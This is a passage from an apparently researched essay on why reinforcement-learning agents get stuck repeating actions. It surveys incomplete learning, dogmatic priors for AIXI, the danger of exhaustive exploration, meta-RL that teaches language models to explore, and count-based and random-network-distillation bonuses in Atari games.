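Economists call this kind of lock-in "incomplete learning" and found it by studying how shops set prices. A seller who doesn't know how many customers would pay a higher price can find out only by charging it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated the possible prices as levers of a slot machine and showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn which price is best. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, considered a much broader class of problems and found that the decision-maker's beliefs settle,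 but not always on the truth. Learning completely is the best policy in some cases but not in others. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced the effect to discounting in a general bandit problem where following the Gittins index is optimal.

Even if a capable goal-pursuer will explore, it can therefore sometimes stay permanently wrong about which action is best. Repeating an inferior action doesn't by itself show that an AI system failed to explore sensibly.

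### Beliefs that forbid exploring

In the lever examples, the agent's starting beliefs were reasonable. The value of information depends on those beliefs, and bad enough ones can stop the agent from exploring at all.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could produce. It updates these weights on everything it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it models an agent with unlimited computing power. The prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, so whoever defines AIXI has to choose one.

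Leike and Hutter constructed what they call the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any routine that a computer could follow, however bad. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives the agent zero reward for ever once it deviates. If this world has 99% of the weight and rewards range from 0 to 1, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01, even if every other possible world would give it the maximum reward. As long as the routine's expected value stays above that, AIXI keeps to it.

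Experience can't correct the belief, because an agent that never deviates can't tell the two kinds of world apart. The punishing world is a decoy like those Slivkins and colleagues describe, and here it traps a perfect planner. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent rewarded for predicting a string of ones and zeros. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI could stick to a routine that gets only every third digit right, though tossing a coin would get half of them. Such a prior can also keep AIXI pulling any one lever, or repeating any loop of states, if the expected reward is above zero.

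Looking further ahead makes this worse, even though patient agents explore more with ordinary levers. An agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by the threat of eternal punishment, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting the digits if its horizon is a single step.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two other bad priors. The indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an AIXI with a limited lifetime, so its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The Gödel prior prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from taking any action.

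These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind the first two unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural language for this purpose, so there is no principled way to dismiss the bad ones. They also note that the best calculating agent does approach optimal behaviour in environments where it can always get back to where it was, provided it looks further and further ahead over time. The result doesn't show how often real systems have priors like these, but it does refute the strongest version of the goal-based view, on which enough intelligence guarantees enough exploration whatever the agent believes at the start.

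Leike and Hutter argue that an agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting early, while it still relies heavily on its prior, and then never gathers the evidence that would correct that prior. Adding a separate push to explore helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a plausible guess at random and acts on it for a while, as one of the successful divers did. On its face, this supports the drive view, since even an agent with unlimited computing power learns more if something besides its goal makes it explore.

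### The danger of trying everything

The extra exploration can be dangerous. Theorists call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation. AIXI doesn't meet this standard, but some agents with added exploration do, at least on average over time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the true environment, any agent that meets the standard will with probability 1 eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

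The proof starts from the fact that no amount of failure rules out later success. Suppose the agent has tried a course of action a thousand times with poor results. In some possible world consistent with everything it has seen, the next try leads to perfect reward forever. An agent guaranteed to do well in every possible world must therefore try again. The same reasoning applies after the next failure, and to every other course of action, so the agent tries everything infinitely often.

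That includes whatever would destroy it. If an action with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time stays available, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving a thousand tries and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. The agent can avoid destruction only if it becomes permanently unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count that as incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself would have lost a great deal of its ability to do anything else.

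They assume that no agent can get near-perfect reward forever. They show that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling, run into the same trouble even without this assumption. Asymptotic optimality is also an odd standard to aim for, because an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could there.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Weighing the value of information is the right way to decide such a question, and he was right not to try because the chance of success was tiny and the harm from failure would have been enormous.

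Cohen and colleagues also give an example of a calculating agent that explores and then stops. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action may give a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards, or it may never give any. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, and sees a 1 in 4 chance that the second action gives the reward from the first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, trying the second action immediately is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent has to explore early on. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will never give a reward rises to at least 102 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to stop. It may be wrong, since the rewards could start at step 5,000. Cohen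 and colleagues call it reasonable for an agent like AIXI to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that don't.

The theorem applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable world. An agent whose drive to explore fades with time or steers it away from danger would fall outside the theorem, but it would lose the guarantee of eventually doing well in every such world. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee does this more often when it expects to learn more, and less and less over time. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

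Both results weaken the case that permanent repetition is a defect more curiosity would fix. An agent that calculates perfectly may stop exploring too early, but one that never stops exploring will eventually do something fatal if its world is dangerous enough. Any sensible agent therefore has to accept some risk of missing the best option.

### When the calculation is too hard

The most practical objection to the goal-based view is that nobody can do the calculation it requires. An agent with two actions and two possible results has four possible experiences per step and, after 20 steps, about a trillion possible histories. To plan perfectly, it would have to work out what it would learn and do in each of them. Osband and colleagues gave this difficulty as a reason to look for substitutes that need less computation.

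The usual reply is that the agent's estimate only needs to be accurate enough to guide its choice. In the lever example, the test was worth making whether three pulls remained or three million, so an agent that knew only roughly how many remained would still choose correctly. Calculating also takes time and computation, so an agent can stop when more precision is unlikely to change its choice.

But a simple estimate may look a lot like a drive. A programmer might approximate the Gittins index by adding a small bonus for levers the agent has rarely pulled. In the code, that bonus would be an intrinsic reward of the sort the drive view recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this. They describe human-style curiosity as one method of getting valuable information and pure calculation as another, and think real AIs will probably use a third. They also say that an AI rewarded early in training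 for exploring at random might develop instincts about information, though these would be very unlikely to match human curiosity.

In practice, the views differ on how an agent treats information it can't use. Suppose an agent could learn the answer to a riddle that has no bearing on its goal by giving up a little progress toward that goal. An agent that seeks information only for its goal will decline if it can see that the answer is irrelevant, even if it estimates values crudely, while an agent with a curiosity drive may accept. Both would try a promising new lever, so watching them explore useful things won't tell them apart.

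The reply is stronger for highly capable agents than for weak ones. The simulated bird in Singh and colleagues' experiment had a goal and still got stuck, because it could not represent what it might learn by checking another corridor. A goal gives an agent a reason to explore, but the agent must also be able to recognise when it doesn't know something that matters.

### Benefits that nobody can foresee

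Another objection is that some discoveries are valuable in ways no calculation would predict. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a person who digs up an odd-looking patch of ground out of curiosity, with no reason to think it matters, and finds buried treasure. An agent that investigated only where it expected a benefit would seem bound to miss the treasure.

They answer that the person's curiosity is selective. People are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution shaped these reactions because some kinds of oddity were more often worth investigating than others. Another mind could look at the same history and form the concept of information that turns out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then decide to investigate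 all mysterious squawking, and to dig up discoloured ground when digging takes little effort.

This needs only a small extension of the formula. The textbook version adds up the benefits of particular answers. The agent can't list what might be under the ground, but it can use the average benefit for the whole category. If 1 odd patch in 100 has hidden something worth ten hours of work, a patch is worth six minutes of digging on average, so the agent should dig wherever it can finish in less than six minutes.

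Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is poorly tuned for the modern world. People long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, and the mathematical explanation often bores students even though it is far more useful. An agent that revised its averages as it went along could become interested in a newly useful subject much faster than evolution could produce that interest in humans.

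Their argument is about superintelligence, and it is persuasive for an agent that already has a good record to generalise from. An agent without one has to guess how much exploring is worthwhile, and if it guesses too low, it may never find out. If it assumes that odd patches are worth ten seconds each, it will never dig, and so will never learn that the right figure was six minutes. The superintelligence they imagine avoids this by exploring its surroundings at random and setting aside time for topics that seem unimportant, because experience has shown that this is useful in the long run. To have that experience, the agent must either have explored before it had any evidence that doing so was worthwhile, or have learned from a record that someone else had made.

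## The view that reward and varied training teach exploration

The third view of the cure for getting stuck in loops is that an agent can learn to explore through training. Suppose its designers train it on thousands of different tasks, and it gets more reward on the ones where it looks around before settling on a plan. It may acquire the habit of looking around without having any drive to do so, and without calculating what each piece of information is worth.

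David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton put forward the general thesis in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They proposed that a powerful agent, learning by trial and error to maximise reward in a rich environment, could develop most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence, because those abilities help it get reward. Singh had also worked on the simulated bird that got stuck when eating worms was its only reward. That result is consistent with the thesis, which is about powerful agents, because the bird was a very limited learner.

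### When curiosity would emerge

The writer Gwern Branwen applied this idea to curiosity in 2023, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He argues that no ability has a special status. An agent won't learn to explore if it can solve its environment without exploring. It won't learn to remember if the environment changes too fast for memories to stay useful, or if the environment barely changes, because training can then build the solution directly into its policy.

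Gwern says curiosity is useful, and so emerges, only when four conditions are met. The environment must be too unpredictable for evolution or training to settle the best behaviour in advance, but not so unpredictable that discoveries are useless. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward, which is why plants are never curious and plant-eating animals are not very curious. It must live long enough for the benefits of learning to make up for the time and effort, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old. It must also have a memory.

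These are roughly the conditions under which information has a positive value by the formula in the previous section, but the agent doesn't have to calculate that value. Trial and error during training has already reinforced the kinds of investigation that tend to be worthwhile, and the agent may follow the resulting habits without representing the reason for them.

Play is Gwern's main example of an ability that depends on circumstances. A kitten has to practise pouncing because there is no way to copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and need only a few seconds or minutes to adjust to its particular body. Training can teach this adjustment by never presenting exactly the same simulated body or surroundings twice, so that the network adjusts to the real world as it would to another simulated variation.

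### Substitutes for curiosity

Gwern also lists ways for machines to get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. They can learn from other people's data, including many hours of video of people doing foolish things, or explore in simulation. Machines in a large fleet can share their experience, so that some member has already met almost any situation. Random actions alone may provide enough variety. Or each member of a population can act unquestioningly on a different hypothesis about the world, and the others can learn from the outcome.

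All of these help, but the first four have clear limits. Existing data can't cover what nobody has tried, and a simulation contains only what its makers put in. Random choice, even by many robots, rarely finds a reward that requires a long sequence of right choices. A million robots choosing at random between two options at each step will find a reward that requires 20 right choices in a row about once per round of attempts, but they will need about a million rounds to find one that requires 40.

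The population of committed robots explores in a directed way. Suppose 100 robots know a lever that gives a reward of 0.6 per pull and find an unfamiliar one. As in an earlier example, a good lever gives a reward of 1 on nine pulls in ten, a bad one does so on one pull in ten, and this one has a 0.3 chance of being good. About 30 robots act as if the lever were certainly good and pull it, while the other 70 act as if it were certainly bad. The robots then pool their results. If the lever is good, about 27 of the 30 pulls are rewarded, and almost all the robots pull it in the next round. If it is bad, about three pulls are rewarded, and almost none of the robots pull it in the next round.

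The fleet as a whole behaves as if it were curious, although no single robot weighed up what it might learn. Gwern compares the individual agents to "zealous closed-minded fanatics". Unlike the lone agents in Cohen and colleagues' proof, a fleet can learn from a robot's destruction, provided the accident doesn't destroy the rest of the fleet.

### Thompson sampling

A single agent can use the same method by committing to one hypothesis at a time. This is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about how the world works. It draws one at random according to those probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then updates the probabilities based on the result and draws again.

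With the same two levers, the agent starts with a 30% chance of drawing "good". If it does, it pulls the unfamiliar lever. If that pull fails, the probability that the lever is good drops to 4.5%. At that point, the perfect calculator in the previous section permanently stopped pulling it, but the Thompson sampler still draws "good" about once in 22 pulls and tries again. One success brings the probability back to 30%, and a second raises it to 79%. If the first two tries both fail, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and the next try comes after an average of 190 pulls.

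The probability never reaches zero, so the agent never abandons the lever completely, but it also occasionally pulls levers that really are bad. For a calculating agent that discounts future rewards, some of those pulls would be a waste.

Committing to one guess at a time is also slow when an agent gets only a few attempts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *MetaCURE* with a simulated walking robot that had two attempts at each task and got an informative reward only near an unknown target speed. An agent that explored by Thompson sampling tended to hold one speed for a whole attempt. Their agent covered the range of possible speeds in the first attempt and reached the right one in the second.

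### How an agent learns to learn

Their agent had learned that strategy through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from its own recent history. Within a task, the policy is fixed, and the agent adapts only by remembering what has happened so far. Across tasks, training adjusts the policy so that adapting this way earns more reward.

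A small calculation shows how this can produce exploration without paying for it separately. Suppose that each task offers ten pulls of the levers in the first value-of-information example, where the known lever pays 0.6, the unfamiliar one pays 0.3 on average, and testing it once raises the average for later pulls to 0.72. A policy that always pulls the known lever earns 6 per task. A policy that tests the unfamiliar lever once and then uses the better one earns

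0.3 + 9 × 0.72 = 6.78.

Over thousands of such tasks, training that increases total reward should favour the second policy. If each task offered only one pull, testing would earn 0.3 instead of 0.6, so training should remove it. An agent without memory would gain nothing from testing either, because it couldn't use the result.

### Exploration from reward alone

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested their prediction that an agent would explore without an exploration bonus if its tasks repeat, it has a memory, and its training gives weight to later rewards. They call the agent's objective greedy, meaning only that it has no bonus for exploring. In their main tests, rewards from later episodes still counted, so the model wasn't greedy in the earlier sense.

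The researchers started from a Llama language model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and trained it to estimate the value of each available action. The two sets of tasks were three-armed bandits and Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole. In this version of Frozen Lake, the agent earned more for reaching the goal faster. Each bandit or grid lasted for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the score of an oracle given the answer in advance.

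| Average episodes per task | Bandit: greedy with some random pulls | Bandit: Thompson sampling | Bandit: trained model | Grid: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The model beat Thompson sampling when tasks repeated, even though it had no explicit exploration rule. Rentschler and Roberts point out that Thompson sampling is designed to perform well in the long run, so a method adapted to short tasks could do better on them.

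Scores also depended on how much memory the model had. In the main bandit experiment, the model had access to its last 1,024 tokens (units of text, which here recorded actions, observations and rewards) and scored 0.704. With 64 tokens the score fell to 0.547, and with 32 it fell to −0.052, no better than chance. In the grid, where each episode takes up more tokens, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

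These drops are only indirect evidence about exploration, because they are drops in reward. With one episode per task, no method can use what it has learned, so every method should score about 0 whether or not it explores. An agent that explored a lot and then forgot everything would also score about 0. The results show that the benefits of exploring disappear without repetition and memory, but they can't show directly that agents stop exploring.

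In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained the model to maximize only reward in the current episode. Surprisingly, it did about as well on the bandits as before. Its choices in a new task were erratic at first and became steadier with experience. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary with the details of its context in a way that resembles random draws from a posterior distribution, so that choosing the highest estimate approximates Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that no established theory supports this explanation. In the grid, where exploring took several steps, removing the weight on later episodes reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408, so this accidental randomness was a poor substitute for accounting for later rewards.

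### Where the variety came from

The main weakness of this experiment as evidence for the third view is that the model didn't collect its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated all of it in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random. They also filled the model's memory with random play before each test, but don't say whether this play came from the task being tested. Even if the play came from other tasks and revealed nothing about the current one, it gave the model a varied context to respond to.

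So the model learned to explore from reward alone, but this was possible only because random play had already done some exploring. This fits Gwern's list of substitutes, which includes plain randomness. Random play works here because it soon tries every arm of a three-armed bandit and reaches most of a 16-square grid. It would have been nearly useless if reaching the reward had taken 20 correct choices.

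Even with this help, the model didn't always explore well. In some trials it never found the goal, and in others it found one by luck and stopped looking. In the worst failures, it wasted moves walking into walls. Rentschler and Roberts pooled the model's steps over ten trials in one grid. From the eighth episode on, 73% of those steps were still on the starting square and the square next to it, though the goal was five moves away.

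### When exploring loses reward at first

Agents that collect their own data during training can fail much more completely. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes how this happens when exploring means giving up reward early on. A new agent doesn't yet know how to use what it discovers, so exploring only lowers its total reward. Training therefore teaches it to avoid exploring, and without making discoveries it never learns how to use them.

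The ten-pull example has this trap. An agent that tests the unfamiliar lever but ignores the result and picks levers at random earns 4.35 on average, less than the 6 it would get by never testing. Testing earns more than not testing only once the agent acts on the result in about 68% of its later pulls. Until then, each step of training pushes the agent away from the policy of testing and always acting on the result, which would earn 6.78.

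Norman and Clune built three kinds of task with this structure. The first was a bandit with 100 pulls, in which one arm always paid 0.5 and the others paid 0 on average, though the best of them usually paid much more. In the second, an agent moved blindly around a grid with hidden rewards and penalties, with the penalties larger and more common. In the third, the agent steered through a maze to visible sites that each had a 30% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gave −1. They compared their method with established ones that train a single policy on total reward.

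| Method | Bandit | Hidden treasure | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore (separate exploring and exploiting policies) | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² (one policy, total reward) | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX (one policy, total reward and a fading novelty bonus) | left out | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

Four of the five RL² agents learned to pull the guaranteed arm every time, for a total reward of exactly 50. In the maze, all five learned to spin in place. When Norman and Clune reduced the guaranteed reward from 0.5 to 0, RL² explored and did well, even though the new version offered strictly less reward. Longer training did not help the stuck agents.

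This is lock-in during training, and it contradicts the simple form of the thesis. Exploring would have increased total reward in all three kinds of task, but training on total reward didn't produce it. Exploration can therefore be the best policy for earning reward without the learner finding it. Rentschler and Roberts's model probably avoided this lock-in because its data were random, so it couldn't stop gathering evidence about the options that looked bad.

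The results don't clearly favor a curiosity drive either. HyperX adds a reward for visiting new situations and reduces it to zero during training, yet four of its five agents barely moved in the maze. First-Explore instead trains one policy only to exploit and another only to explore, and credits the explorer when the exploiter's next attempt beats all its earlier ones. The explorer has its own incentive, but that incentive is based on task reward. The explorer also has no reason to avoid harm, and Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might try out mistakes that hurt people.

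Xu, Liu and colleagues applied a related idea to simulated control problems in *Learning to Explore with Meta-Policy Gradient* (2018). A "teacher" policy gathered experience, a "student" policy trained on it, and the teacher was rewarded for the student's improvement. The teacher tended to visit unfamiliar situations, although it was not directly rewarded for novelty.

*MetaCURE* gives more direct support to the drive view. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict what would happen next from the agent's experience so far, and another to predict it after being told which task the agent was in. Their intrinsic reward was

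error of the first predictor − error of the second.

The intrinsic reward is large where the agent could find out which task it faces. It is close to zero for pure noise, which neither network can predict. In a noisy region of one test, the second network's error averaged 1.312, while the intrinsic reward averaged −0.006. When Zhang and colleagues removed only this reward, they reported a "massive decrease" in performance.

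The task rewards were sparse during training as well as testing, which is where a drive should help most. The intrinsic reward also requires someone to tell the second network which task it is, so it is available only in training. The finished agent explores without it, using a skill it learned partly through that drive.

### Teaching language models to explore

A language model starts with many examples of exploration, because its training text includes accounts of how people investigate things. Ordinary reward training on single tasks tends to narrow what it tries. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether training on many tasks, or over several attempts at the same task, teaches it to explore instead.

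In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on ten groups of tasks that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, customer service and murder mysteries. The model attempted most tasks 20 times, with its randomness increased so that the attempts would vary. The researchers then trained it to imitate the best attempts and to prefer them to worse ones. Its success rate rose by an average of 47% relative to its original value across the ten groups.

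The more important test was on tasks the model had not practised. In one, it had 20 pulls to find the best arm of a bandit. After training only on the other nine groups of tasks, it named the right arm 62.25% of the time, up from 42.25%. Tajwar and colleagues held back other groups in the same way, and the model improved on those too, though only minimally on the code-breaking game Mastermind. Some of what it had learned about how to investigate carried over to quite different problems.

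Tajwar and colleagues want the agent to gather only the information it needs for the task, not everything it could find out, so the method isn't a curiosity drive, despite the paper's title. They also note that the starting model must already succeed sometimes, since the method can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. As in Rentschler and Roberts's work, the initial variety came from randomness.

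In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) increased the reward for exploration by training a model, Qwen3-4B, over sequences of up to three attempts at each task. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection that it could read on the next attempt. Reward from the next attempt counted towards the present one at 0.6 of its value, so a failed attempt that revealed something useful could still earn credit. They compared this method with the best of four ordinary training methods, using the same number of attempts in each training step. The table gives success rates in per cent.

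| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | Meta-reinforcement learning, first attempt | Meta-reinforcement learning, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Extra attempts barely helped the ordinarily trained agents, which tended to repeat much the same sequence of actions. The other agents did worse than these on the first attempt in Minesweeper and Webshop but far better by the third. This would be expected if they gave up some early success to gain information, and it happened without a novelty bonus. Their advantage also extended to two kinds of household chore absent from training, where success rose from 58.1% to 81.0% and from 36.0% to 50.2%.

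The best weight for later attempts depended on the task. In Minesweeper, where early clicks reveal a lot about the board, a weight of 0.9 worked better than 0.6. Keeping only the reflections, without the record of earlier attempts, improved results on all three tasks. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a short summary gives clearer guidance. Training took about twice as long because the attempts had to happen one after another.

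Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, set a harder test of whether the skill transfers. They trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, giving them three episodes per game and rewarding only the number of successes. They then tested the models on Mastermind and on finding a way through unknown mazes, neither of which was in the training set. A 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these games and did much better than models with standard reward training. Larger models gained more. The tests were short, with at most nine moves per episode in the maze and three guesses in Mastermind, partly because the whole history had to fit in the model's context.

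Other papers have extended the approach. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that search for information and reports relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% across eight benchmarks. *MAGE* (2026) trains language models against a varied population of opponents and reports that they adapt to opponents they haven't met. *METTA* (2026) measures repetition directly, though not in a language model. Its agent, which has a long-lasting memory, covered more of a maze than the comparison agents, and its paths overlapped less from one episode to the next.

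In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the remedy. They put language-model agents in simulated environments for up to 100 steps with no task except to learn as much as possible, and counted how many places, objects and possible actions from a fixed list each agent discovered. Agents trained on task reward stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar situations. The researchers then alternated task training with training that rewarded discoveries on the list. They report that this substantially increased both exploration and later success at tasks.

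Their discovery reward is an intrinsic reward of the kind that proponents of the drive view recommend. But the narrowness they found came from training for task completion, which gives an agent little reason to gather information for a later attempt, so the third view predicts it too. As a remedy, training over several attempts requires the designer to provide tasks in which early discoveries help later, whereas the discovery reward requires a list, prepared in advance, of what a good explorer should find. A designer can write that list for a simulated house, but not for a place nobody has explored.

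## Do game-playing agents get stuck without exploration incentives?

Video games offer the longest record of how agents behave with and without an incentive to explore. The agent sees the screen, presses buttons and gets its reward from the score. For years the standard hard case was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about an explorer who collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. Its first level has 24 rooms.

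The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is a key in the opening room. To get it, the player has to climb down a ladder, go down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns one reward in about half a million actions, which is about nine hours of play at the usual four frames per action. Nagel gives the same figure, but for whole games.

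In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari games from the screen alone, but not Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists DQN among the early agents that could not reliably find a way out of the game's first room. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that most published agents had average scores close to zero.

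### Random actions and entropy

DQN did explore, using a rule called ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it took the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it took a random one. The same rule got the greedy agent unstuck in the two-lever problem.

*A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) gives 0.05 as the standard value of ε and explains why the ε-greedy rule works badly in Atari games. The agent acts so many times a second that one random action changes very little. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to come up for air, ε-greedy exploration did not produce the series of actions needed to surface and dive again.

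Other agents have policies that give each action a probability, and their designers often reward them for keeping those probabilities even. They add a term to the objective:

β × H, where H = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a).

H is the policy's entropy, π(a) is the probability of action *a*, the sum runs over all actions, and β sets the weight of the entropy term. A policy that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that takes the same action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has 0.24 bits. The entropy term discourages a policy from settling on one action too early. Bellemare and colleagues say that A3C, an agent of this type, needs the term to produce any sensible results. Even with it, A3C failed to score 50% better than random play in 15 of 60 Atari games.

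*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies random action choice as undirected exploration because, unlike directed methods, it doesn't use information about what the agent has already tried.

### Counting visits

The simplest directed method is to count how often the agent has tried something and pay a bonus that shrinks as the count N grows:

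bonus = β / √N.

The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This makes the bonus large where the agent's estimate could be badly wrong, so adding it makes the estimates most optimistic where the agent has the least data.

Suppose the greedy agent from the two-lever problem now picks the lever with the higher sum of average and bonus, with β = 1. Lever A has just paid out and lever B has failed, and for simplicity A's average is already 0.6. B's sum is 0 + 1/√1 = 1. A's sum is 1.6 after one pull, 1.1 after four and 0.98 after seven, at which point the agent goes back to B. B has a four-in-five chance of paying out on that pull. If it does, its sum rises to 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 and the agent pulls it again.

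If B fails a second time, its sum drops to 0.71 and the agent tries it again only after 88 pulls of A. After a third failure, B's sum is 0.58, and the agent never tries it again because A's sum never falls that low. The chance of three straight failures is 0.008, compared with 0.2 for the single failure that was enough to make the agent abandon B before. The size of the bonus matters a great deal, though. With β at 0.5, B's sum would have been 0.5 after its first failure, and the agent would never have tried it again. A common remedy in bandit problems is to let the bonus for a neglected lever grow slowly with the total number of pulls.

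In a game, the bonus also has to draw the agent towards places many steps away. Count-based methods do this by treating the bonus as reward when they estimate values:

value of a situation = max over *a* of [expected reward + γ × expected value of the next situation + β / √N].

Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), where N is the number of times the agent has seen a screen. The bonus is 0.5 for a screen it has never seen, 0.05 for one it has seen once and 0.005 for one it has seen a hundred times. With a discount factor of 0.99, a new screen 20 steps away is worth 0.41 now. Spending those 20 steps among screens it has seen a hundred times each would give a total of less than 0.1.

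### Counting screens that never repeat

A plain count is nearly useless in a video game, because the same screen rarely appears twice and almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with a pseudo-count, which treats similar screens as partial repeats. They used a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives a screen before learning from it, and ρ′ the probability after learning from it once. The pseudo-count is then

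N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.0100 to 0.0200, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new to the model. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. When the model just counts how often each exact screen has appeared, the pseudo-count equals the ordinary count.

The idea was tested on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time.

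The bonus greatly improved the agent's play in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Within 50 million frames the agent consistently got through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. A3C failed to learn in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

### Rewarding prediction error

Schmidhuber's 1991 idea of paying an agent for its prediction errors is difficult to apply to raw pixels, since much of what changes on a screen is irrelevant. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, proposes predicting a summary of the screen instead. One network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, its features, and learns to work out from two successive lists which action the agent took in between. This favours features that the agent's own actions affect. A second network takes the current features and the action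 and predicts the next features. The bonus is its error:

bonus = ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

Random network distillation, or RND, is simpler still. Burda and colleagues start with a neural network f whose weights are random and never change. Fed a screen, it produces a meaningless but fixed list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits, and the bonus is

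‖f̂(screen) − f(screen)‖².

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is low in familiar places and high in new ones. When Burda and colleagues trained the second network mostly on handwritten zeros, its error on another digit fell as they added more examples of that digit. The correct output depends only on the screen, so random events in the game don't keep the error high. This protects RND from the "noisy television" problem that affects simpler curiosity rewards.

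They added the bonus to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and compared it with PPO alone on six games with sparse rewards.

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
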